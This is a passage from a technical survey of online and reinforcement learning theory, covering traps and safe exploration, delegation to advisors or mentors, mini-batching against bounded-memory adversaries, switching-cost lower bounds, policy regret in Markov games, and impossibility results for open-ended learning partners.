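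Their theory also covers environments with traps, but its guarantee there is weaker. The benchmark is the worst-case value, which is the best average that remains attainable after every finite history, much as in open-ended regret. Under a version of value-stability adapted to this benchmark, one policy can earn at least the worst-case value in every environment of a countable class. The worst-case value is 1 with the unforgiving partner but 0 in Kosoy's two environments, so the guarantee is empty for those two.

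### What the guarantee costs

The theorem on value-stable environments gives no rate of convergence. A policy may earn no reward for a billion steps and still be self-optimising, and the search may take longer the more environments precede the true one on the list. Running the policy also requires the optimal behaviour for every environment it considers and the probability of the whole history under the mixture. Arora and colleagues describe the algorithm as intractable. They treat bounded memory as a condition that serves the same purpose as rapid recovery but permits a practical algorithm with finite-time bounds.

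Agents that discount future rewards also depend on recovery. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that this method's undiscounted regret is sublinear if the environment satisfies a recoverability condition and the discounting meets a technical requirement. Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment and maximises discounted reward can have linear regret. Suppose one choice gives a reward of 1 per step for 20 steps and then 0 forever, while another gives 0.5 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first has a discounted value of about 8.8 and the second only 5, so the agent takes the first. After step 20, its undiscounted regret grows by 0.5 per step.

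### Exploration when mistakes can be fatal

The tests in Ryabko and Hutter's procedure are harmless if the agent can always recover. But if the list also contained the unforgiving partner and its mirror image, a test could be an irreversible mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how general this problem is.

Asymptotic optimality is a weak requirement. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap easily meets this standard, since no policy could do better from there. Weak asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the two values to vanish only on average over time.

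Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment gives near-maximal reward forever (the No Heaven assumption). Under this assumption, any event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or no longer able to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it became unable to destroy itself.

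The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in any kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose an agent stops trying one of them after n attempts. Some computable environment is identical to the true one up to that point, but one more attempt there would bring maximal reward forever. The agent's whole history is consistent with this environment, where it falls permanently short of the best value and so isn't asymptotically optimal. If one of the courses of action it must repeat has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue.

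The No Heaven assumption rules out cases where the agent is already doing as well as possible. In the running example, an agent that earns 2 per round knows from the payoff table that no move can give more, so it has no reason to try a2. If it thought some move might give 3, it would have to keep looking for that move.

The result applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent with better prior knowledge could dismiss the idea that one more leap from a cliff will lead to paradise. The term "incapacitated" is also broad, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event could become inaccessible for obscure reasons that have little to do with real incapacity. But the known asymptotically optimal agents do behave this way, even without the No Heaven assumption. They include Thompson sampling and Inq, an agent that explores more when it expects to learn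 more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq is optimal when its horizon is bounded, and leaves open whether more farsighted agents can achieve the same.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent, which maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, may eventually stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 1/2. Another may start paying 1 at some unknown time, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to this never happening. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the outset raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt would then reduce the expected value to below 0.46, so the agent stops trying. It may miss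 a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider such caution reasonable given their theorem.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

An agent can also learn about traps from an advisor who already knows them. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor. The advisor's action affects the environment as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and its result. Kosoy argues that avoiding traps always requires prior knowledge, which people have for any task they can perform, and that delegation is an attractive way to pass this knowledge on because much of it is hard to formalise.

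In every state, the advisor must never take an action that reduces the best attainable long-run value, and it must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε > 0. Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane. An ε-sane advisor can still perform poorly. In an environment without traps, an advisor that chooses actions at random is ε-sane if ε is small, so an agent that always delegates may have high regret.

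The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the agent starts with N hypotheses. Each of these specifies both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check:

- At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the optimal policy for it.
- Before every action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action according to all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If not, it delegates.
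- It updates its beliefs after every step, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

With the unforgiving partner and its mirror image, one delegation is enough. If the agent would otherwise play a1, it delegates, because an advisor who knew the partner was the mirror image would never play a1. An advisor who knows the partner then plays a1 or a2, which tells the agent which partner it has. From then on the agent earns 2 per round, compared with the 3/2 it could guarantee without help.

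The same reasoning limits the number of delegations in general. The agent delegates only if its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so it can expect each delegation to yield some minimum amount of information. The total information available is finite, because there are only N hypotheses.

Kosoy states the regret bound in terms of the discount factor γ. Regret is normalised to lie between 0 and 1, and it is at most

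C · [N⁶ ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1)]^¼ · (1 − γ)^¼,

where C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t reflects how costly a non-fatal mistake can be. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−¼). Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, the bound goes to zero for very patient agents. With γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, the agent cares about some 100 million steps, and the last factor of the bound is 0.01. The number of delegations is then on the order of 100, apart from the other factors.

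Those other factors are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, and assuming C = 1 and t = 0, the bound falls below 1 and becomes informative only at a horizon of about 28 million steps. With a hundred hypotheses, the horizon must be about 55 trillion steps. The agent must also set its parameters in advance for a particular discount factor. Some risk of a trap remains, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis if that hypothesis's probability happens to fall below the threshold.

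### Later work on asking for help

Later researchers extended this approach to richer environments, but usually measured the agent against a lower benchmark. The Mentee agent of Cohen and colleagues works in any computable environment. It leaves all exploration to a mentor, and defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. The probability that it defers goes to zero, and in the limit its policy is at least as good as the mentor's, but it is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. It could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

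Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and with traps that gave a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than Thompson sampling, Inq and a third asymptotically optimal agent, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee also earned more than the mentor, and deferred to it in about 7% of steps.

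Both Kosoy's agent and Mentee maintain beliefs over complete models of the environment, which usually requires too much computation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, rely on similarity between situations instead. They assume that if the agent uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, the loss is at most proportional to the distance between the two. The agent can then act alone in familiar situations and ask the mentor for help in unfamiliar ones.

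Plaut and colleagues' agent tries to maximise the probability of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. Sublinear regret is far too weak for this purpose, because an agent that causes 1,000 catastrophes in a million steps averages only 0.001 per step. They therefore require the total gap between the mentor's and the agent's probabilities of avoiding catastrophe to go to zero.

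Even with similarity and a mentor, if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help in only a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even when the mentor would never cause one. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal, then an agent can make both its regret and the share of steps in which it asks for help go to zero.

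*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It covers MDPs with infinitely many states, some of which the agent may never be able to leave. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so everything the agent loses in a trap counts. Both the regret and the number of questions are sublinear. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance, which may be well below the optimum.

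Learning also becomes very slow if a situation takes many numbers to describe. With n numbers, the regret bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Reducing the bound on average regret to a tenth therefore takes 10⁴ times as many steps if n is 1, and 10²² times as many if n is 10.

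## Environments that forget: what bounded memory makes possible

An agent without an advisor can still do well if its mistakes stop affecting its losses after a fixed number of rounds. Arora and colleagues define an environment as having a memory of m if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. In the running example, the short-memory partner has a memory of 3, while no finite m is large enough for the unforgiving partner. A penalty for changing actions needs only m = 1. Within this limit, the rule that determines the loss can change arbitrarily from one round to the next, and a hostile opponent may have chosen all the rules in advance.

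### Holding an action until the environment has adjusted

EXP3 may change its action in any round, so it rarely observes what an action earns after the environment has adjusted to it. This hurts it in the seller example from Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, where honesty earns 1/2 per day, and cheating earns 1 for one day but then keeps customers away for the next two. EXP3 always keeps its external regret low, and in this example low external regret forces policy regret to grow linearly.

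Arora and colleagues proposed a method called mini-batching, which runs EXP3 or a similar algorithm at a slower pace:

1. The algorithm chooses an action.
2. The agent plays this action for τ rounds in a row, and the algorithm receives no information during this time.
3. The agent gives the algorithm a single number, the average loss over the τ rounds, as if only one round had passed.
4. The algorithm updates its probabilities and chooses again.

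With τ = 47, a batch of honest days earns the seller at least 0.479 per day, even if no customers come on the first two days. A batch of cheating earns at most 1/47, or about 0.021, per day because cheating pays only once. EXP3 now compares earnings over whole batches and learns to be honest. In 2012, Arora and colleagues left open whether EXP3 needed the modification, and the seller example shows that it does.

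Their theorem covers any algorithm whose external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), even in an adaptive environment. If τ is larger than m, the mini-batched version satisfies

policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term comes from learning which action is best. The algorithm makes only about T/τ decisions, but the agent must keep to each one for τ rounds.

The second term accounts for the environment's memory. R bounds the gap between the algorithm and a fixed action y, where y replaces the algorithm's choice in one batch at a time and the earlier batches stay unchanged. In the first m rounds of each batch, the loss from y still depends on actions from before the batch, so it can differ by up to 1 per round from the loss the agent would have had by always playing y. From round m + 1 of the batch, the loss depends only on y, and the two losses are identical. External regret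 over batches therefore differs from policy regret by at most m per batch, or Tm/τ in total. The last term covers the rounds left over when T is not a multiple of τ.

Longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second. For EXP3 with k actions, R(J) = √(7Jk ln k), so with two actions the first term is about 3.115 · √(Tτ). Arora and colleagues' standard batch length, τ = (7k ln k)^(−1/3) · T^(1/3), does not depend on m. With two actions and a million rounds, it is about 47. An agent that knows m can instead choose the τ that minimises the bound, which is about 218 for m = 5.

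| Batch length | Learning | Memory | Leftover rounds | Total | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **47** | 21,356 | 106,383 | 47 | 127,786 | 0.128 |
| **218** | 45,994 | 22,936 | 218 | 69,148 | 0.069 |

These are worst-case limits, so the actual regret may be far smaller. Knowing m helps more when m is large, because the limit grows roughly in proportion to m with the standard batch length, but only in proportion to its cube root with the best one. For m = 40, the limit per round is 0.87 with the standard length and 0.14 with the best. The limit is much higher in short games. With m = 5 and only 1,000 rounds, it is 0.71 even with the best batch length.

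With EXP3, the bound on policy regret grows like T^(2/3), so cutting the bound on average regret by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many rounds. In general, mini-batching turns external regret of order T^q into policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)). For example, Arora and colleagues use an algorithm for choosing a point in a continuous space with convex losses. The algorithm has external regret of order T^(3/4), and its mini-batched version has policy regret of order T^(4/5).

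An agent that knows m can also leave the first m rounds of each batch out of the average. The averages it passes on then no longer depend on earlier batches, so the algorithm that receives them only needs to work in oblivious environments.

### Why a faster rate is usually out of reach

Arora and colleagues did not know whether any method could beat T^(2/3). A year later, Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir showed in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) that no method can if the agent sees only its own losses. This holds even in one of the mildest adaptive environments, where the past matters only because each change of action adds 1 to the agent's loss. For every strategy, some sequence of losses makes the expected regret at least T^(2/3)/40.

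In the construction, the losses of two actions rise and fall together at random, but one action is always slightly better. An agent that stays with one action sees only the common movement, so it has to switch to find out which is better. Suppose the difference is 0.01 and the game lasts a million rounds. The random movement between rounds is much larger than 0.01, so the agent needs on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches to detect the difference, and these add about 10,000 to its loss. If it switches much less often, it can't tell which action is better and may lose an extra 0.01 in a large share of the million rounds, which also adds up to thousands. T^(2/3) is 10,000 here. The agent would need fewer switches to detect a larger difference, and it would lose less per round by missing a smaller one.

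The losses in this construction can drift outside the range from 0 to 1. In *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013), Dekel, Ding and colleagues designed random movements that keep the losses within this range, and proved the same lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) gives the optimal rate as (T/log T)^(2/3), slightly below the T^(2/3) of the best earlier algorithm. Mini-batching, a very simple method, is thus close to optimal in its dependence on T.

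With switching costs, an agent that sees the losses of all actions can do better, because it can observe the other action's loss without switching to it. The best possible regret then grows only like √T. But Feng and Loh prove that this advantage disappears in general, even if the environment's memory lasts only one round. In their example, the loss in each round is the switching cost plus a delayed loss that depends on the previous action. The agent sees the current loss of every action, but the delayed part is the same for all of them because the previous action has already been played. To learn about the other action's delayed loss, the agent has to switch to that action and incur the switching cost. The regret is again of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

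### Trying out strategies on a flexible partner

Mini-batching as described compares constant actions over batches of fixed length. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) introduced the strategic experts algorithm, which compares whole strategies, called experts. It usually follows the expert with the highest average reward so far, but sometimes picks one at random, less often as time goes on. Each time it selects an expert, it follows that expert for longer than before and then updates the expert's average.

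Long trials matter when the partner plays tit-for-tat. Suppose an agent faces the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from Liu and colleagues and chooses between two experts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. If the agent has been cooperating, n rounds of defection earn 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round, an average of 0.2 + 0.8/n. If it has been defecting, n rounds of cooperation earn 0 in the first round and 0.6 in each later round, an average of 0.6 − 0.6/n. Defection has the higher average in trials of up to three rounds, and cooperation does in all longer ones.

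Loftin and Oliehoek state the condition under which the algorithm has no adaptive regret, which is that the partner is flexible with respect to the experts. This means that there are constants c and r > 1/4, and a value μₑ for each expert e, such that after every history and for every trial length s,

E[ |average reward of e over the next s rounds − μₑ| ] ≤ c · s^(−r).

The constants must be the same for all histories, so the agent can rely on a trial of a given length at any point in the game. The short-memory partner is flexible with respect to the two constant actions. In the worst case, an agent that starts to play a1 earns 0, 1 and 1 in the first three rounds and then 2 per round, which is 4 points less in total than if it had earned 2 from the start. The average over s rounds is therefore within 4/s of the long-run value, and a trial of 100 rounds is accurate to within 0.04. The unforgiving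 partner is not flexible, because constant a1 is worth 2 per round after some histories and 1 after others.

Flexibility and bounded memory overlap, but neither implies the other. An environment that ignores the agent's past actions has bounded memory, but it is not flexible if its losses keep changing, because the agent's actions then have no fixed long-run value. A flexible partner may remember the whole game, as long as old rounds have little influence.

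De Farias and Megiddo later developed a more general method in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004) and defined more carefully the value an agent can learn. Loftin and Oliehoek also mention Follow or Explore, which allows the necessary trial length to grow with the number n of rounds played, but only more slowly than n^(1/4). After 10,000 rounds, n^(1/4) is just 10, and many partners who learn from the whole game need much longer trials.

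### Opponents who respond to whole policies

A Markov game adds to the repeated game a state that both players' actions change, such as the positions of cars on a road. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that efficient learning in such games is impossible if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes how it responds over time.

An opponent with bounded memory and a fixed rule for responding can still be too hard to learn against when the agent has exponentially many policies to choose from. With two actions in each of 50 situations, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵. If the opponent can respond to each policy in an unrelated way, the agent learns nothing about the others by trying one. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent, meaning that it responds similarly to similar policies. Under this assumption, their algorithms achieve policy regret of order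 √T over T episodes.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, by Raman Arora alone, extends this to games with a hidden state. In each of the H steps of an episode, both players receive signals about the state and then choose their actions at the same time. The theorem relies on three main conditions:

- The opponent responds to the agent's last m policies by a rule that never changes.
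- The response is smooth. If the agent's behaviour changes only slightly from the opponent's point of view, the opponent's action probabilities also change only slightly.
- The observations are revealing. If two models of the world disagree about what an action does, the disagreement shows up with some minimum strength in the agent's next κ observations.

The agent must also know a class of models that includes the true one, and none of these models may treat any possible course of events as extremely unlikely. Arora cites a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang that shows why the smoothness condition is needed. In it, the opponent has bounded memory and the observations are revealing, but sublinear policy regret is impossible because the responses are not smooth.

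### One policy at a time, with a test

Raman Arora's algorithm divides the episodes into epochs and uses one policy in each:

1. The agent finds the model that best explains all the data so far, and keeps every other model that fits nearly as well.
2. Among these models, it looks for the one that promises the highest reward under some policy, and adopts that policy.
3. It uses the policy for m − 1 warm-up episodes and discards the data, so that the opponent's response can settle.
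4. It continues with the policy for up to 2ᵉ more episodes, where e is the number of the epoch. After each episode it tests whether the promising model still fits, and ends the epoch early if some other model explains the data much better.

If the model chosen in step 2 is correct, the agent is already using the best policy. If the model is too optimistic, the agent's rewards and observations will eventually contradict it.

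Without the test in step 4, the agent could stick with a bad policy for too long. Arora proves this with an example in which the opponent never reacts. One action pays 3/4 on average and all others pay 1/2, but the agent assumes that an untried action might pay as much as 7/8. With a million rounds, the example has 21 actions. The agent tries a new action in each epoch, and the epochs last 2 rounds, then 4, then 8, and so on. The game ends in the 19th epoch, which alone takes up nearly half of the rounds. If the agent leaves the good action until last, it never gets to try it and loses 1/4 in every round. With the test, the agent drops each bad action once the payoffs have made 7/8 implausible.

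The algorithm's policy regret, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, is at most

H · √(β · d · T) + m · H · log T.

Here β reflects how many models the agent has to tell apart, and d is the Eluder dimension, which measures how often a model can fit everything the agent has seen and still be badly wrong about the next policy. Arora also proves a lower bound of order √(d · T), so no algorithm can improve on this dependence on d and T. The lower bound applies even if the agent sees the state and the opponent always does the same thing. In that case, the agent only has to find the best of several actions whose average rewards are nearly equal, but that alone produces regret of order √T.

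### Why √T is possible here

In the lower bound for switching costs, the losses keep changing, so the agent can compare two actions only by going back and forth between them, and each comparison requires a switch. In the Markov game, the world and the opponent's response function stay the same. Observations from episode 10 are still valid evidence in episode 10,000, so the agent can compare a policy it used long ago with the one it is using now.

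The agent therefore needs few changes of policy. In a million episodes, at most about 20 epochs run to their full length. Others end early, but only after the agent has collected strong evidence against the current model, and the algorithm requires more evidence if the opponent's memory is long. As a result, the total reward lost in warm-up episodes also stays within the √T bound. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* reports a similar result for bandit problems with random but stable rewards, where Agrawal, Hegde and Teneketzis had already found asymptotically efficient policies despite switching costs.

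The better rate does not guarantee fast learning in practice. For a game with ten hidden states, two actions and five possible signals per player, episodes of ten steps, and κ = 2, Arora's formulas give a d of about 2.5 million and a β of at least 50,000, ignoring constants. The bound is lower than the worst possible regret only after more than 100 billion episodes. The algorithm is also hard to run, because step 2 requires searching over many models, and finding the best policy in games with a hidden state is difficult even if the agent knows the correct model. Arora suggests drawing a model at random from the agent's beliefs instead, but whether this has the same guarantee is an open question.

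### Memory that fades gradually

Few opponents forget everything at a fixed cutoff. Arora therefore also considers an opponent whose impression z of the agent is a weighted average of its previous impression and the agent's current policy:

zₜ = γ · zₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ) · φ(πₜ).

Here φ(πₜ) is a list of numbers that describes the policy in episode t, and γ is between 0 and 1. If the agent keeps its policy constant, the influence of earlier policies is multiplied by γ in every episode. Users in Google's ad experiments adapted in roughly this way.

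The only change the algorithm needs is a longer warm-up of about ln(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes. For T = 1,000,000, this is 146 episodes if γ = 0.9 and 1,451 if γ = 0.99. Regret still grows like √T for a fixed γ, but the guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1.

### When a memory of one round lasts forever

So far, the environment has had a limited memory of the agent's actions or policies. In a repeated game, an opponent can also remember its own moves. Liu and colleagues show that this can make a bounded-memory opponent impossible to learn about, because it can use those moves to carry information forward indefinitely.

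Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent has two additional moves, M1 and M2. If the opponent cooperates, the agent earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the opponent defects, the agent earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The opponent opens with M1 or M2, and its later moves depend on only the last round:

- After M1, it copies the agent's last move.
- After M2, it does the opposite of the agent's last move.
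- After cooperating or defecting, it repeats its own last move.

The agent's first move thus determines what the opponent does in every later round. An opponent who knows the agent's algorithm can open with M2 if the agent is at least 50% likely to start by cooperating, and with M1 otherwise. The opponent then defects forever with probability at least 1/2, so from round 2 the agent earns at most 2.5 per round on average. After M1, an agent that always cooperated would have earned 3 per round, and after M2, one that always defected would have earned 4. RP-Regret therefore grows by at least 0.5 per round. Mini-batching can't help because the agent's first action affects its rewards forever, so the environment does not have bounded memory in the sense of Arora and colleagues.

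Liu and colleagues rule out such opponents by requiring memory to fade exponentially. For some constant γ below 1, whenever two histories agree on the last L rounds, the opponent's probability of taking each action after one history must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other.

This must hold even for L = 0, when the two histories have nothing in common. An opponent that repeats its last move with certainty breaks the rule, because its probability of cooperating is 1 after some histories and 0 after others. With γ = 1/2 and two moves, it can repeat its last move with a probability of at most 2/3. Each repetition then loses some of the information about the first move. After ten rounds, the first move's effect on the opponent's current probabilities is (1/3)¹⁰, or less than 0.00002.

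Two more conditions are necessary. The alternatives with which RP-Regret compares the agent must change slowly, with total variation that grows more slowly than T, and they must not have perfect memory. Suppose the agent has to guess which side of a coin the opponent will show, and the opponent always shows the side the agent is less likely to guess. The agent is wrong at least half the time. An alternative that can change freely from round to round would guess right every time, so the agent's regret grows linearly. A single unchanging strategy with perfect memory could also guess right every time, by counting the rounds and prescribing a guess for each.

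### Algorithms for low RP-Regret

These conditions are also nearly sufficient. If memory fades exponentially for both the opponent and the alternatives, and the alternatives change slowly, Liu and colleagues can achieve sublinear RP-Regret, but only with an oracle that solves difficult optimisation problems. The problems are difficult because the probability of a history is the product of the players' action probabilities in each round, which makes the expected loss non-convex in the agent's strategy. A search that makes small improvements can then get stuck at a poor solution.

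Their second method avoids the oracle by minimising a weaker measure, Local RP-Regret. This measure is the sum, over all rounds, of what the agent would have gained by changing its strategy in that round alone. The loss is linear in each such change, so the agent can improve its strategy by ordinary gradient descent. A strategy can have low Local RP-Regret even though a coordinated change over several rounds would improve it. Liu and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of the stag hunt from random starting points. In this game, two players earn 1 each by hunting a stag together and 0.5 each by both hunting hares. Minimising Local RP-Regret led to the better outcome more often.

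The guarantee for this method requires γ to be at most 1/(2(N + 2)), where N is the number of players. With two players, the limit is 1/8. The agent can then ignore everything more than ten rounds back and lose at most about 0.011 per round. But with two actions per player, the regret bound still contains a factor of 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million.

A limit of 1/8 also rules out most of the behaviour that makes adaptive opponents interesting. The closest a partner could come to tit-for-tat would be to cooperate with probability 8/15 after the agent cooperates and 7/15 after it defects. In the prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues use to motivate RP-Regret, cooperating would lose the agent at least 0.2 and raise its expected payoff in the next round by at most 0.8/15, or about 0.05, so its best response would be to defect every time.

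The third method minimises RP-Regret itself and allows the opponent to react much more strongly, but the opponent's strategy must change slowly over time. It treats the last M rounds as the state of a Markov game. The agent adjusts the long-run frequencies of each state and pair of actions, rather than adjusting its strategy directly, because the average loss is linear in these frequencies. The frequencies also depend on the opponent, whom the agent doesn't control, so the algorithm constrains them to stay close to what the opponent's strategy would produce.

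Every player's strategy, and every alternative strategy, must give each action at least some minimum probability. A partner who plays tit-for-tat but makes the wrong move 5% of the time meets this condition. With such a partner, constant cooperation earns 0.57 per round and constant defection earns 0.24, so an agent with low RP-Regret has a reason to cooperate.

To bring the average RP-Regret below ε, the third method needs a number of rounds proportional to Δ/ε⁴, where Δ is the total change over time in the strategies of the opponent and the alternatives. If Δ stays the same, halving ε takes 16 times as many rounds. Both this method and the gradient method use the opponent's complete strategy from past rounds, including what the opponent would have done after histories that never occurred. A player who sees only the opponent's moves does not have this information.

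## Partners that forgive but cannot be learned

The strategic experts algorithm needs a flexible partner, meaning one for which a trial of a given length is equally reliable at any point in the game. A partner who learns from the whole game often violates this condition, even if it forgives the agent's early mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek asked whether forgiveness alone, with no limit on how long it takes, is enough for an agent to learn, and proved that it isn't.

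### Trials that have to keep getting longer

In the running example, an agent that has played a1 for n rounds with the fictitious-play partner must play a2 for more than n rounds before it benefits. A trial of n/2 rounds averages 0, although a2 is worth 2 per round in the long run.

This breaks the flexibility limit, which caps the error of an s-round trial at c · s^(−r). With c = 4 and r = 1, the constants that fit the short-memory partner, the error of an eight-round trial should be at most 0.5. But after 16 rounds of a1, eight rounds of a2 give an error of 2. For any c and r, a long enough run of a1 will break the limit.

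To get accurate estimates with this partner, an agent has to keep lengthening its trials. After 1,000 rounds of a1, the average from a2 takes about 20,000 rounds to come within 0.1 of its long-run value. By then a1 is 19,000 rounds behind a2, so an equally accurate test of a1 takes about 380,000 rounds. The necessary trial length grows in proportion to the number of rounds played, much faster than even Follow or Explore allows.

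### Forgiveness without a time limit

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore replace flexibility with a weaker condition. A partner φ is open-ended with respect to a set of experts E if every expert e in E has a value μₑ such that

V(e, φ | h) = μₑ for every history h,

where V is again the long-run average reward. Whatever the agent has done so far, it can still earn μₑ by following e from now on. The condition puts no limit on how long it must wait for that. Every flexible partner is open-ended, but the unforgiving partner is neither.

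Fictitious play is open-ended with respect to constant actions in every fully cooperative game, where both players receive the same payoff. To see why, suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent plays e in every round after a history of h rounds. Let ε be the smallest payoff gap between the partner's best reply to e and any worse reply. Over s rounds of e, the best reply would earn at least sε more in total than a worse one, and over the earlier rounds it would earn at most h less. The partner must therefore play a best reply to e once s exceeds h/ε, which is a finite wait that grows with h. It then continues to do so for as long as the agent plays e.

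Fictitious play is value-stable in the running example, so Ryabko and Hutter's procedure can still learn to do well with it if given a list of value-stable partners that includes it. The impossibility result applies to an agent that knows only that its partner is open-ended.

### The theorem

Loftin and Oliehoek use a coordination game in which each player has N actions, with N at least 3. The agent earns 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and the experts are the N constant actions. For every learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner with whom the agent's adaptive regret is at least

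½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where δ is any number between 0 and (N − 2)/N. As N grows and δ shrinks, the bound approaches ½, which is half of the most the agent could earn per round.

The bound also applies to open-ended regret, which does not count the lasting effects of early mistakes. With an open-ended partner, early mistakes have no lasting effects, so the two measures are equal.

The proof begins with a partner who picks each of the N actions with probability 1/N in every round. With this partner, the agent earns 1/N per round on average, whatever it does. The partners that defeat the agent behave identically to this one until the agent has probably stopped testing the action that would have paid off. How they do this depends on whether the agent ever stops exploring.

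### An agent that eventually settles

Suppose the agent's algorithm always ends up repeating one action forever. With the random partner, the agent has settled by some round τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Given that it has settled by then, some action e among the N is its final choice with probability at most 1/N.

The agent now meets a partner who plays at random until round τ. After that, the partner plays e whenever the agent's previous action was e, and plays at random otherwise. This partner is open-ended because, after any history, always playing e earns 1 per round in the long run, while always playing any other action earns 1/N.

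An agent that has settled on an action other than e can't tell this partner from the random one, and it earns 1/N per round. The agent can do better only if it hasn't settled by round τ or has settled on e, and the combined probability of these is at most δ + 1/N. Its average reward is therefore at most 2/N + δ, and its regret is at least (N − 2)/N − δ, which is close to 0.8 with ten actions.

### An agent that never stops exploring

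The agent in the previous case would have done better to retry every action from time to time. But if an agent never stops switching actions, a partner who knows its algorithm can predict when it will switch next.

Each time the agent takes up a new action, this partner calculates a number of rounds within which the agent will almost certainly switch again. It plays at random for that long, then matches the agent's action until the agent switches. If the agent tests an action for 100 rounds, the partner plays at random for all 100 and would have started matching it in round 101. If the next test lasts 1,000 rounds, the partner plays at random for all 1,000. The agent would eventually earn 1 per round by staying with any action, but it leaves each one just before the partner starts to match it.

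If the agent randomises, the partner's predictions can fail. Loftin and Oliehoek let the i-th prediction fail with probability at most δ/2^(i+1), so the partner waits more and more cautiously. The probability that any prediction ever fails is then at most δ, even over an infinite game. The agent earns at most 1/N + δ per round, so its regret is at least (N − 1)/N − δ.

This partner is enough to defeat the strategic experts algorithm and Follow or Explore, since neither ever stops exploring.

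### An agent that may do either

An agent can also leave to chance whether it ever settles, for example by flipping a coin at the start. Let γ be the probability that the agent never settles when it plays with the random partner. The partner who waits for the agent to settle causes a regret of at least (N − 2)/N − γ − δ, and the partner who predicts its switches causes a regret of at least γ · ((N − 1)/N − δ). Raising γ lowers the first bound and raises the second.

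Loftin and Oliehoek simplify the comparison by replacing N − 1 with N − 2. With x = (N − 2)/N − δ, the two bounds become x − γ and γx. They are equal at γ = x/(1 + x), where both are x²/(1 + x). The larger of the two is at least this value for every γ. Since x is below 1, this value is at least x²/2, which is the bound in the theorem.

The table gives the guaranteed regret per round for very small δ:

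| Number of actions | Agent always settles | Agent never settles | Any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| **10** | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| **100** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

Randomising between settling and exploring thus gives some protection, at least against these two partners. With many actions, the best γ is close to ½.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no algorithm can have a guarantee that covers all open-ended partners. The partner in the theorem depends on the agent's algorithm, and no single partner defeats every algorithm. For example, the partner who predicts switches would give the maximum score to an agent that played its first action forever. We therefore cannot infer from the theorem how often an agent would fail with the partners it is likely to meet.

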